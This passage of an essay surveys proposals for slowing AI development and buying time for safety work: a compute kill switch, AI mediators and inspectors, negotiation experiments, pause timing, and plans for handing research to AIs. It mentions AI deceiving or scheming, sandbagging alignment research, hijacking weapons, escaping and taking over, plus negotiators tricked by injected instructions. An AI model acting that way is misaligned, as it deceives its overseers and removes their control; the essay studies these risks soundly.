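The switch would take years to become effective, however, because the chips companies already own would not contain it. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year and every new industrial chip has the switch from today. Chips without it would make up a tenth of the total after about 25 months and a hundredth after about 50. On the critics' schedule, AGI would arrive after 36 months, when the switch could cut computing power by about 96 percent (1 − 1 ÷ 3³). Any time governments spent negotiating would add to the delay.

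Someone would also have to make governments accept the proposal. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes a user who called it naive because it would need military enforcement, which the user said would clearly not happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. That is true, but it does not answer the objection about enforcement. A country that wanted to keep its data centres running could build chips without the lock, and other countries would then have to decide how to respond.

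Letting each of three bodies shut down nearly all the world's AI also gives a few officials a lot of power, although they could only stop the AI, not use it. They might hesitate to shut it down once hospitals and businesses depended on it. The overhang argument also applies if factories keep making chips during the pause.

Buterin regarded the soft pause as a stopgap. He estimated that a laptop will probably be able to do anything today's supercomputers can do within five years, so the world would have to use the time to build lasting defences. He believed that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, far more than Larsen and his co-authors had estimated for a year with AI assistants. But the soft pause would also switch off most of those assistants. Defenders would have to harden computers and develop vaccines with 1–10% of their previous computing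 power, because Buterin had designed the signatures so that the three bodies could not exempt anyone.

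## AI tools for existential security, 2024 to 2026

Buterin's soft pause would have switched off most of the AI systems that could help people use the pause. In March 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world might cope with very advanced AI, wanted to get the most useful of these systems working sooner. Some of these systems would help rival developers agree to slow down. If that worked, AI would give safety researchers more months to work as well as help them get more done in each month.

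### What existential security requires

Their goal is existential security, a term from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. He calls a risk existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. Existential security is a state in which this risk "is low and stays low".

Existential risk does not have to be zero, but *What is existential security?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a very small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually if it never falls. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 82 percent.

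A pause lowers the risk only while it lasts, so it cannot provide existential security by itself. In Ord's plan, humanity first gets past the most pressing dangers and then keeps later ones small. MIRI's 2017 plan had similar stages but relied on a minimal aligned AGI for the first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt looked for many smaller tools that people could start building immediately.

Earlier, Lukas Finnveden's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (Forethought, 2024) listed work that would be valuable if AI transformed the world within about ten years, leaving out work on aligning or controlling it. Most of the listed work would be useful even if AI were guaranteed to be aligned. The last part also considers what to do if people can neither align AI nor keep misaligned systems out of powerful positions. In that case, they might still be able to give those systems somewhat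 better dispositions. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt refer readers to Finnveden's work on AI that helps people reason, the subject of the first of their three clusters.

### Three clusters of tools

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) starts with epistemic tools, which help people understand what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An AI forecaster with a long public record of accuracy might persuade two governments that distrust each other's experts. This could matter a great deal in Carlsmith's example of two countries deciding whether to rush, since the case for holding back depends on both believing that a joint slowdown would cut the risk to 10 percent. Other epistemic tools would check facts, or help people think through moral questions before they make an irreversible mistake.

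The second cluster, which includes automated negotiators and inspectors, helps groups reach and keep agreements. The third deals with particular dangers and includes AI that does alignment research, finds security holes or detects the spread of a new virus. Better security could also buy time, because a developer whose model weights are hard to steal keeps its lead longer and has less reason to rush. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that other tools might help indirectly (AI that improved harvests could make war less likely, for example), but they guess that the most important tools are in the three clusters.

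### Why a few months could matter

Companies will build most valuable AI tools without encouragement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought extra effort might bring an obviously profitable tool forward by only weeks or months, and a neglected one by many months or even years. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it protects against. This applies Bostrom's argument about the order of inventions to different uses of the same technology.

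They add that the tool has to arrive early enough for people to build other things on it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI becomes good enough to serve as an arms inspector in month 50, and that developer A reaches the dangerous level in month 60. If nobody has prepared, a company might take eight months to build the inspector and two rival governments another six to test it, so it would be ready in month 64. If people had already collected the training examples, written the tests and shown early versions to both governments, the remaining work might take six months. The inspector would be ready in month 56, leaving four months to make a deal.

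There are four main ways to bring a tool forward:

- **Data and tests.** Someone who wants AI to help leaders avoid bad decisions could collect examples of past mistakes for training it. A good test of negotiating skill would give developers a target and let a model practise automatically. The best tests would improve the skill without also making the model better at everything else.
- **Scaffolding.** This is software around a model that gives it tools or divides a job into steps. The next model may make the software useless, but the work could still be worthwhile if it adds a few months of use at a critical time.
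- **Compute.** As AI systems take over research, whoever allocates the chips will increasingly decide which tools improve. Company leaders or governments could reserve chips for safety and coordination tools.
- **Obstacles outside AI.** A tool may work but have a confusing interface, or handle private data in a way that customers cannot accept. Institutions may also need time to prepare for using it.

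Learning algorithms are missing from this list because they are usually too general. A better learning algorithm would also improve the dangerous uses of AI.

Even successful work on these tools may not matter for long. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) warn in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* that companies may soon do the same work anyway, or that better AI may make it trivial to repeat. New methods can also make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation programs. They therefore recommend work that will be useful soon and work that the market neglects. Data that many kinds of model can use is a safer choice than software for one model.

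### Acting without permission

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up good tools to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because it needs less agreement. If one company gives up a profitable invention, another may make it, but anyone can build a forecasting tool without first persuading everyone else that it is important. They also think efforts to slow technology are somewhat adversarial, since delay has downsides for other people, while almost everyone can support a useful tool.

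Developers can build a tool without their rivals' consent, but an AI negotiator or inspector can slow AI only if rivals agree to use it. Not needing consent helps most in security and biological defence, where each person who installs the protection gets some benefit.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk should make AI tools for existential security a focus in 2025, and that more than half might eventually work on related projects. In 2022 Larsen and his co-authors had wanted 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers to buy time, mostly by persuading people. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expected their proposal to be easier to scale, because hundreds of people can build different tools at once but have to compete for the attention of the same few politicians. They also thought policy might not keep up with AI progress.

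The 30 percent figure is a judgement, with no published calculation behind it. A failed tool usually does less damage than a clumsy campaign, so Habryka's and Shah's objections to mass outreach apply less strongly to building tools. But many people would be building things that commercial firms were about to build with far more money. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt noted that it can be better to wait and let cheap AI do a task later.

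### How rivals could agree to go slower

Forethought developed the coordination cluster further in 2026. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* introduced a series about tools that might help people handle rapid AI progress. One article in the series, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes six technologies that might be possible in the near future, ranging from AI that helps a group make a decision to inspectors that can read secret records without revealing them.

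Suppose developers A and B would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. They have to agree on terms, and each may fear that revealing its real position will weaken it in the negotiation. A might privately accept a pause of up to eight months, while B would insist on at least four and also wants A's safety research. In a short meeting between executives, A might offer two months, B might demand a year, and they might leave without a deal.

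With automated negotiation, each company would have an AI delegate that read its documents, asked executives about anything unclear, and built a model of what they wanted. The delegates would then talk to a neutral mediator, an AI system run by a third party that both companies trusted. The mediator would hear both private positions and could propose six months with shared research, without telling either company how much further the other would have gone. Each delegate would take the proposal to its executives and explain why getting more was difficult, but the executives would still decide whether to accept it.

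The process could also handle more parties than a meeting can. A deal might need five AI companies and three governments, and people would struggle to compare all the combinations in time. AI systems could search many possible agreements and work out which coalitions might accept each one, an example Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had already given.

The next difficulty is that B might sign and then continue training in secret. A could ask to see B's computers and records, but these also contain the research that A would most like to copy. Governments could count chips or send human inspectors, but an inspector who understands AI research well enough to detect cheating would also understand B's secrets.

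The sketches suggest that both sides choose an AI auditor to answer a short list of questions, such as whether B has trained a model above an agreed size since March. The auditor would examine all of B's records and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would then report its answers, how sure it was of them, and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. Both sides would receive the report, and then the operator would delete B's data.

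A neutral AI could also settle arguments about the terms, such as whether a series of small training runs counts as one large run. The parties could deposit money in advance, and the loser would forfeit some of it automatically. Companies might accept this under an ordinary contract, but governments have no higher court to enforce the decision, so they would need another reason to obey it.

### What a trusted inspector is worth

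Grace's 2022 game can show why inspection might change a rival's decision. In the game, building AI uses up one of your ten units and carries a 50 percent risk of disaster. If you think the other player has a chance *p* of building in secret, you lose 10*p* units on average by holding back and 1 + 5*p* by building. Holding back is better only if *p* is below 20 percent.

Suppose an inspector catches a cheating player three times out of four, early enough for the other player to build too. Holding back then loses 7*p* on average, because you lose 6 when the inspector catches the cheat and 10 when it does not. Holding back is the better choice as long as *p* is below 50 percent, so players who are fairly suspicious of each other could still keep an agreement.

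False alarms can remove this advantage. Without them, if *p* is 30 percent, you lose 2.1 by holding back and 2.5 by building. If the inspector wrongly accuses one honest player in ten, and each false accusation makes both players build, the loss from holding back rises to 2.52. The example also assumes that a player who starts late is at no disadvantage, which would be optimistic in a fast race.

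*Racing to Ruin*, a more formal analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia, concludes that rival firms can slow down together if they trust one another enough and are transparent enough about what they are developing, according to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 468*. An inspector could provide some of that transparency, and could also replace some of the trust, but only if both firms trusted the inspector.

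### What a mediator cannot overcome

Even an excellent mediator depends on what the parties tell it. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary bargaining process can complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy when neither side knows what the trade is worth to the other. Each side has an incentive to exaggerate, and sometimes both exaggerate so much that the deal fails.

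In a standard example, the buyer's and seller's valuations can each be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The best possible process completes only 56 percent of the trades that would benefit both. The trades that fail are those with a gain of less than 25, so the process still captures 84 percent of the total gain. This is mildly encouraging for a slowdown that both sides think would prevent extinction, because the gain would be very large, but less so if one side thinks the danger is imaginary.

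*Defense favoured coordination design sketches* acknowledges that bargainers may gain by lying, and aims for a process in which lying is rarely useful. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, readers discussed a claim that the losses from this problem are small in practice. One reader looked at a paper on the question and was not reassured, because it assumed that each side had only a few possible valuations, while real bargainers can have any number.

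### Experiments on AI mediation

The best evidence that AI can help people agree comes from a group at Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Across the experiments, 5,734 people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

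Participants usually worked in groups of five. For each question, they had five minutes to write their opinions in private. One language model then wrote many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predictions as in a ranked-choice election and showed the winners to the group. People ranked these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of their favorite. The system used the criticisms to write revised versions, and the group voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

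To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

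This is a modest advantage over amateurs. The human mediators did not get a round of criticism, and the study does not show how a professional diplomat would have done. A separate group of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The criticisms helped improve the statements. In three sets of groups, 64 to 68 percent of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. People might prefer a statement they have worked on, so the researchers ran another test with 50 groups in which everyone wrote criticisms but only one version of the machine received them. The groups still ranked that version's statements higher.

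Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with a position, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 and an evenly split group scored 0. The average score rose after people used the machine, but not after they only exchanged opinions. A separate trial with a representative sample of the British public gave similar results.

A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, notes that the machine took seconds to write a statement while human mediators took minutes. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms it gave minority opinions more weight than that. The essay also says the model may predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who do not write standard English. Two governments would have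 good reason to worry if a mediator understood one of their languages much better than the other.

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but raises more basic questions about what deliberation is for. It argues that AI should support the human relationships that make democracy work. This also matters for negotiations over AI, because officials who have to defend a deal for years may need to understand how they reached it.

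### Trials of AI negotiators

An AI delegate has to bargain for one person, whereas the Habermas Machine mediates between people. In 2022 Meta tested an AI called Cicero in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players represent European powers and make private promises they are free to break. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, exchanging messages with its human opponents. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game. People who later read its messages found that it had sometimes broken its promises, although Meta had tried to make it largely honest.

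In a larger test reported in 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then negotiated with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators reached agreement more often, while dominant ones claimed more of the value in the deals they made. Some entrants also succeeded by putting text in their messages that tricked the other AI into following their instructions. If a company let an AI negotiate its share of a slowdown, the other side could use such tricks to extract its secrets.

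All these experiments were very different from talks between states. Members of the public discussing the voting age had little reason to lie, and nobody had to do anything after approving a statement. A statement can also win support by being vague, while an agreement on AI would need exact limits. Cicero's opponents lost only a game when it betrayed them. None of the tests required parties to keep a burdensome agreement for months while suspecting each other of cheating.

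There is even less evidence for AI inspectors. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted to show that an evaluator could test a secret model with secret questions, but they used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. The protected computation took just over a minute. In a later trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google could not see the evaluator's questions, but the organisers published the method without a score. These trials are a useful start on hiding tests from developers and models from evaluators, but an auditor looking for a secret training run would also have to deal with a company trying to mislead it.

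### How governments use AI in talks

Diplomats mostly use AI for preparatory work. Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир*, a Bulgarian report of a Bloomberg column by Karishma Vaswani, says that the US State Department uses it to translate and summarise documents. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built a searchable "second brain" from speeches and transcripts, but said that people cannot delegate responsibility to a machine. During the Libyan peace process in late 2020, the United Nations used the Remesh platform to gather the opinions of thousands of citizens by mobile phone. Remesh was closer to the Habermas Machine than to an AI negotiator, since it was used to inform the people at the talks about public opinion and left the bargaining to them.

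Governments may also use AI to argue more effectively for what they already want. At a Moscow conference in November 2026 (24 Канал, *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения*, 2026), Vladimir Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev described asking AI how an agreement could better reflect Russia's position (Gândul, *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*). According to Gândul, he did not say whether he had used AI in his talks with the United States over Ukraine. This kind of help might make proposals clearer, but it could also give each side better reasons to refuse the other's.

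Forethought expected diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business. Companies have a reason to pay for cheaper negotiations and quicker arbitration, but confidential inspection needs a large investment first, and most of its benefits would go to people who did not pay for it. Forethought therefore recommended funding from governments and philanthropists. It also suggested starting with small matters, such as office temperature, and checking companies' supply chains before anyone relies on AI to inspect a rival country.

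### Power for small groups

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admitted that coordination tools could help small groups gain power over everyone else and keep it. The sketches mention criminal gangs and people plotting a coup. A mediator that keeps secrets for companies planning a pause could also help companies fix prices in secret. Privacy makes the tools useful to rivals who distrust each other, but it also makes abuse harder to detect.

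Small groups organise more easily than large ones because they have fewer people to consult. Good tools might therefore help the public more than they help conspirators, by letting millions of people find out what they agree on and act together. But the tools could be expensive to run, so wealthy groups might get them first. Forethought called its proposals "defense-favoured" because it wanted to develop only versions that help protection more than abuse. It thought open group discussion had little potential for misuse, but was not yet confident which designs would be best overall. In Forethought's podcast *AI for civilizational sanity*, Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Rose Hadshar discussed whether such tools would favour healthy cooperation or collusion.

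A slowdown among AI companies would require a few very powerful firms to cooperate. They might promise to wait for safety and also agree to keep prices high or exclude newcomers. Publishing the agreement while keeping the technical evidence secret would reduce this risk, and so would giving governments a say in the terms. But outsiders would need a way to check that there was no second, private agreement.

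Another danger is a race to make threats. Suppose a government could give an AI an irreversible order to attack a rival's data centres unless the rival gave up its AI project. Once the rival knew of the order, only giving in could prevent the attack. The rival would therefore want to bind itself first, by ordering its own AI never to give in. If each side committed before learning of the other's commitment, the attack would happen although neither wanted it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also feared that people might use commitment tools to make important choices permanent before they were wise enough to make them.

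A reader of Forethought's newsletter agreed that trusted neutral intermediaries could enable deals that nobody now attempts, but thought the writers had underrated the risks. The reader especially worried about moving from tools that help people coordinate to systems that replace human coordination. Another reader pointed out that an honest AI delegate could put its owner at a disadvantage against a person who exaggerates and later breaks the deal. People might then avoid delegates or demand ones that lie. One of the writers replied that a delegate could withhold information without lying, and that a reputation for honesty might be more useful to its owner than the ability to deceive.

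### Faster AI and untrustworthy tools

Work on helpful tools could also bring dangerous AI closer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought a negotiation tool would have little effect on how soon it arrives. The tool might attract some investment to AI, but it would also occupy talented people who might otherwise have made models more capable. They were more concerned about AI that does safety research, because the same skills could help it build more capable AI.

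Their test is whether having the tool earlier is worth more than the preparation the world would lose if AI arrived sooner. Suppose AI would reach the dangerous level in twelve months, and a research tool would make that happen two months sooner but double the speed of alignment research until then. Without the tool, A would do twelve months of work. With it, A would have ten months at double speed, equal to twenty. On these figures, the tool would be worth building if A used it mainly for alignment and its results were sound. If it doubled the speed of only a tenth of the research, the ten months would equal only eleven, and A would be worse off. The calculation also leaves out politicians and hospitals, which would lose two months of preparation without getting faster.

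A misaligned AI could do particular harm as a delegate or inspector, because it would know both sides' secrets and could influence the agreement. Readers of the 2026 sketches raised this danger too, and one of the writers replied that many coordination tools might need only AI systems too weak to scheme effectively. People could also run older models alongside a new one and investigate wherever their answers differed. This would not help much if the older models could not understand the records well enough to notice a lie.

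## When to slow down, and how much time each plan expects, 2025 to 2026

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* made a similar case in March 2025, the same month Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed their tools. He focused on the risk of people losing control of AI, while they considered several kinds of catastrophe. He also asked when a developer that can slow down only for a while should do so. Other writers have since estimated how much time different actors could gain, from about ten years for cooperating governments to almost nothing for a small team in a company that does not want to wait.

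### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith thinks safety depends on three "security factors": safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. In his story of the cave, these are the heat lamp, the flashlight and the ability to stand still.

AI labor can drive two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same work better. In the safety loop, people use AI they can safely control to strengthen the three factors, which lets them safely use stronger AI to strengthen the factors further. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back. If AI does most of the capabilities research while people still do most of the safety research, Carlsmith expects that companies will soon have systems they cannot control, unless they restrain themselves a great deal. Restraint also slows the safety loop, because people who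 stop building stronger AI lose its help with safety work.

A commenter under the essay objected that each developer has its own level of capability and its own safety limit, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he knew this and had kept the model simple on purpose. The objection matters for buying time because one careful developer's safety loop doesn't restrain other developers unless it produces something they adopt or are forced to accept.

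Carlsmith lists several ways to use AI labor for restraint, including forecasting, negotiation, inspection, cyberattacks on dangerous projects, helping officials write better export controls, and explaining the risks to the public. At the extreme, AI systems in the armed forces could enforce a ban.

Carlsmith contrasts his approach with the pivotal act, which also begins with someone obtaining a very useful AI. He thinks the search for one decisive action misleads people about how safety could improve, because many people and AI systems could each contribute a little. He calls this "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts", and credits the point to Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. But a small contribution could still be forceful, such as an AI disabling one reckless project. An AI that disabled every rival project would be carrying out the act that Yudkowsky described and Critch objected to.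 How much the two approaches differ in practice depends on who orders such attacks and how many they order.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith suggests that a developer who can wait for only a limited time should save that time for the sweet spot where AI can already help a great deal with all three factors but cannot yet seize power.

Better precautions can widen the sweet spot, because a well-guarded data centre can safely hold a stronger system than a poorly guarded one. In the AI 2040 scenario, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, developers pause in the mid-2030s with AIs at about the level of top human geniuses. The data centres' connections are so slow that an AI's weights would take decades to leak out, guards search people for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the systems do. The developers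 plan to spend about ten years using these systems to solve alignment. Nobody builds a superintelligence until then, because these precautions would not contain one.

Carlsmith also gives a reason not to save all restraint for later. People may get better at slowing down by doing it, because they learn to coordinate, set up the systems it requires and make the policy seem normal. A developer that races towards danger and promises to slow down at the last moment gives others reason to doubt that it will, and by then it may have too much momentum to stop.

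An example with invented figures shows how much the practice might be worth. Suppose a developer can pause for six months in total, and a month in the sweet spot is worth five ordinary months of safety research, the lower end of what Larsen and his co-authors guessed. If it keeps all six months for the sweet spot but has only a 30 percent chance of actually stopping then, it can expect the equivalent of nine ordinary months (6 × 5 × 0.3). If it pauses for one month now, and the practice raises that chance to 50 percent, it can expect 13.5 (1 + 5 × 5 × 0.5). The early pause is worth making if it raises the chance above 32 percent.

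Nobody has measured whether practice has this effect. OpenAI's second pause in 2026 covered more kinds of work than its first, which fits the idea, but a new escape had also given the company a reason to stop.

The sweet spot may also not exist, if any AI strong enough to help radically is also strong enough to take over. Or it may be too short to use: if AI speeds up AI research tenfold, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. People might also fail to get good safety work from the systems during that time. They may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and a misaligned AI might deliberately do such research badly while doing its other work properly.

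Carlsmith calls what lies beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them not wanting to. He thinks people may still get useful safety work from AI there, but only if they have already made enough progress on shaping what the systems want.

### How long a wait is worth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also recommends a late pause, but his reasons have more to do with ordinary deaths than with AI labor. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure disease and aging. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to choose when to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient could die while waiting.

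His first calculation counts only people who are alive now. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch then increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

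Bostrom finds that if safety improves with time, a short wait is often better than launching at once. Suppose the risk of launching today is 20 percent, safety research halves it every year, and 2.5 percent of people die each year of other causes. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and the second by 5, so both are worth it. The third lowers it by 2.5 points, about the share of people who die of other causes that year, so the best time to launch is after two to three years. If the risk fell by 90 percent a year, a little over one year would be enough. If it fell by only 10 percent a year, waiting would gain almost nothing.

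Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, except when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

People who want a longer halt can reject the premise that only those alive now count. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be right if those generations count. He has left that analysis for later work, so his single-digit delays apply to people who mainly care about their own lives and those of their contemporaries.

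AI 2040 takes the whole future of humanity into account, but it also aims to finish within a decade or two. Astral Codex Ten explains that the agreement behind the pause could collapse, as arms treaties have. A country might also have hidden a small share of its chips, and AI 2040 estimates that a secret project using them would take somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Better chips and algorithms would also let smaller groups train dangerous systems. If people could hand the most dangerous decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons, to fully aligned AIs, these threats would shrink and superintelligence could wait until 2100 if necessary.

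### Burning a lead and dropping out

AI 2040 depends on governments acting, but a cautious developer may have to slow down without their help. If it is ahead of its competitors, it can "burn" its lead by using that time to go slower. Carlsmith thinks this concentrates power less than a worldwide halt might, since nobody has to control all the other projects. But when everyone is racing, even a developer that races to build a lead it can burn may not gain much of one.

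The developer can also drop out of the race, which means slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. It may think continuing is too risky, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It may hope to ease the pressure on others, or want to act as it wishes everyone in its position would. After dropping out, it can put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away. Carlsmith points out that whoever remains in the race still creates the danger the developer wanted to avoid.

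*Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a LessWrong post that summarises a draft supplement to the scenario, treats dropping out of the race as a serious option for a company that cannot make its AIs trustworthy. The company would give its safety methods to whoever took the lead, and its sacrifice would show governments that it meant what it said. The new leader might not use the methods, although the roadmap adds that a company has selfish reasons to believe it wouldn't. The roadmap considers it very unlikely that a company would drop out, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

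A developer that uses up its lead by slowing down has to decide which work to stop. Some research makes models both safer and more capable, so a company could keep improving its models and call the work safety research. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of Redwood Research considered what should count as "capabilities activities", so that a law or a voluntary agreement could limit the compute that companies use for them. Anthropic's 14-day ban on using a new model for capabilities research depends on the same distinction.

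### Greenblatt's plans

How much time anyone gains depends on who is willing to act. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research sorted the possibilities by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What happens to the AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | governments, in close international cooperation | about 10 years | a large safety effort uses it while AI advances slowly and under control |
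| B | the US government | 1 to 3 years | it goes to a concentrated safety effort |
| C | a leading company | 2 to 9 months | it speeds up safety work until a quick and possibly rough handoff |
| D | a small team inside a company | almost none | the team extracts what research it can with little compute and prepares for a handoff that might be safe |
| E | almost nobody | almost none | hardly any goes to safety, so people try to raise political will |

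Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are his judgements, and the gap between them reflects more than the time each plan allows. A company with a nine-month lead whose management wants to use it for safety will do better than one with the same lead and no interest in safety.

He concludes that people should work mainly on improving Plans C and D, even though Plan A is much safer. To illustrate with invented figures, if Plan C had a 30 percent chance of happening and good preparation lowered its risk by 5 percentage points, the overall risk would fall by 1.5 points. Making Plan A one point more likely and Plan E one point less likely would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points, so advocates of Plan A would have to make it more than two points more likely to achieve the same reduction. That may seem easy to someone who thinks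 a crisis could change politics quickly, and impossible to someone who thinks China and the United States will never agree.

The AI 2040 roadmap gives more detail on Plan C, which is for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. According to the *Distillation*, the company should normally keep advancing until its AIs are just capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. It should then pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy, leaving some for the AIs to use after the handoff. With a large lead, it can pause earlier. If Chinese progress depends mostly on stolen American models, the company can match China's pace, because slowing down early would then use up almost none of its lead.

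During the advance and the pause, the company would also use AI labor to gain extra time. AIs could improve the chips and software that check compliance with an agreement, search for hidden projects, or demonstrate the danger to governments, which might then accept a longer wait. Another option in the roadmap is missiles and drones aimed at data centres, which could extend the lead of the country that had them. According to the roadmap, this work is dangerous, partly because a misaligned AI could hijack the weapons. If the other efforts succeeded, a company that started with Plan C might end up in Plan B or even Plan A.

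Until the pause begins, AI labor may help capabilities more than safety. One of the roadmap's estimates assumes that if AI multiplies the speed of AI research by some number, it multiplies the speed of safety research by that number to the power of 0.6. Safety research then runs 1.9 times as fast when AI research runs 3 times as fast, and 5.1 times as fast when AI research runs 15 times as fast. Under this assumption, the company falls further behind on safety every month unless it holds back or moves people and chips to safety work. According to the roadmap, a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, even if a responsible company carries it out well.

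### The case for an early handoff

A company with only a few months has to decide how much of the work to leave to its AIs. In 2026, supporters of an early handoff described a case in which a rival is three months away from a rapid, self-sustaining burst of AI improvement. To protect the world, the leading company would need stronger AI systems, and making those safe would require advances in machine learning and philosophy that might take people 25 to 125 years. Finishing in three months would mean working 100 to 500 times faster than people could.

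AIs might manage this if they were about as good as human experts at hard-to-check work. They might think 50 times as fast as people and work around the clock, which triples their hours. Replacing 1,000 researchers with 100,000 AI workers might add another factor of 10 to 20, because output grows more slowly than the number of workers. Together these gains multiply to between 1,500 and 3,000, which leaves a margin for experiments that cannot be hurried.

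Human supervision would use up most of the gain. If people had to read and understand each result before the AIs went on, the speedup might be about tenfold, and three months would produce two and a half years of work. Supporters therefore want the company to let its AIs work without waiting for approval, and to do so while the AIs are fairly weak. A stronger AI is more likely to be scheming (secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate) and is better at hiding it. An early handoff also leaves more of the lead for tests and for the AIs' work. If the company delays too long, it may need a more capable AI to finish in time, and building that AI would use up more of the lead.

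The calculation can also be read as a case for buying time. If people insisted on checking everything, the tenfold speedup would finish 25 years of work in two and a half years and 125 years of work in twelve and a half. Plan B might just provide the shorter period and Plan A could come close to the longer one, so anyone who can get that much time has a safer method available. The company's choice also depends on how much work alignment needs, which nobody knows. If it needed only five more years of human research, six months of checked work would be enough, and developer A could use its six-month lead over developer B to do that work without a full handoff.

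An early handoff also gives up the chance that events would have made it unnecessary. If the AIs turn out to be scheming and take over in the first month, it is too late for the rival to stumble or governments to step in during the next two months. The argument also assumes that the company will use its AIs for safety. A company that used it to justify removing human supervision while it kept racing would take the risk without getting the safety benefit.

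Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* accepts much of this reasoning but puts more weight on the danger. It says that a handoff to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability is probably the best strategy left for a developer who is in a great hurry and cannot gain more time. But it also says that a rushed handoff "poses huge risks", and that more time for safety work would be much better.

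Redwood hopes the first trusted AIs could make the next ones more trustworthy, and so on with each generation. The first ones would have to be free of scheming and wise enough to make sound decisions where nobody could check the answer. Most of the difficulty lies in getting this start right. Redwood thinks that if people managed it, the AIs would have perhaps a more than 90 percent chance of handling the remaining risks, even with a lead of only about a month. Redwood also expects that nobody will know exactly how much lead the AIs need, so a company would have to guess how to divide its time between preparation and handoff.

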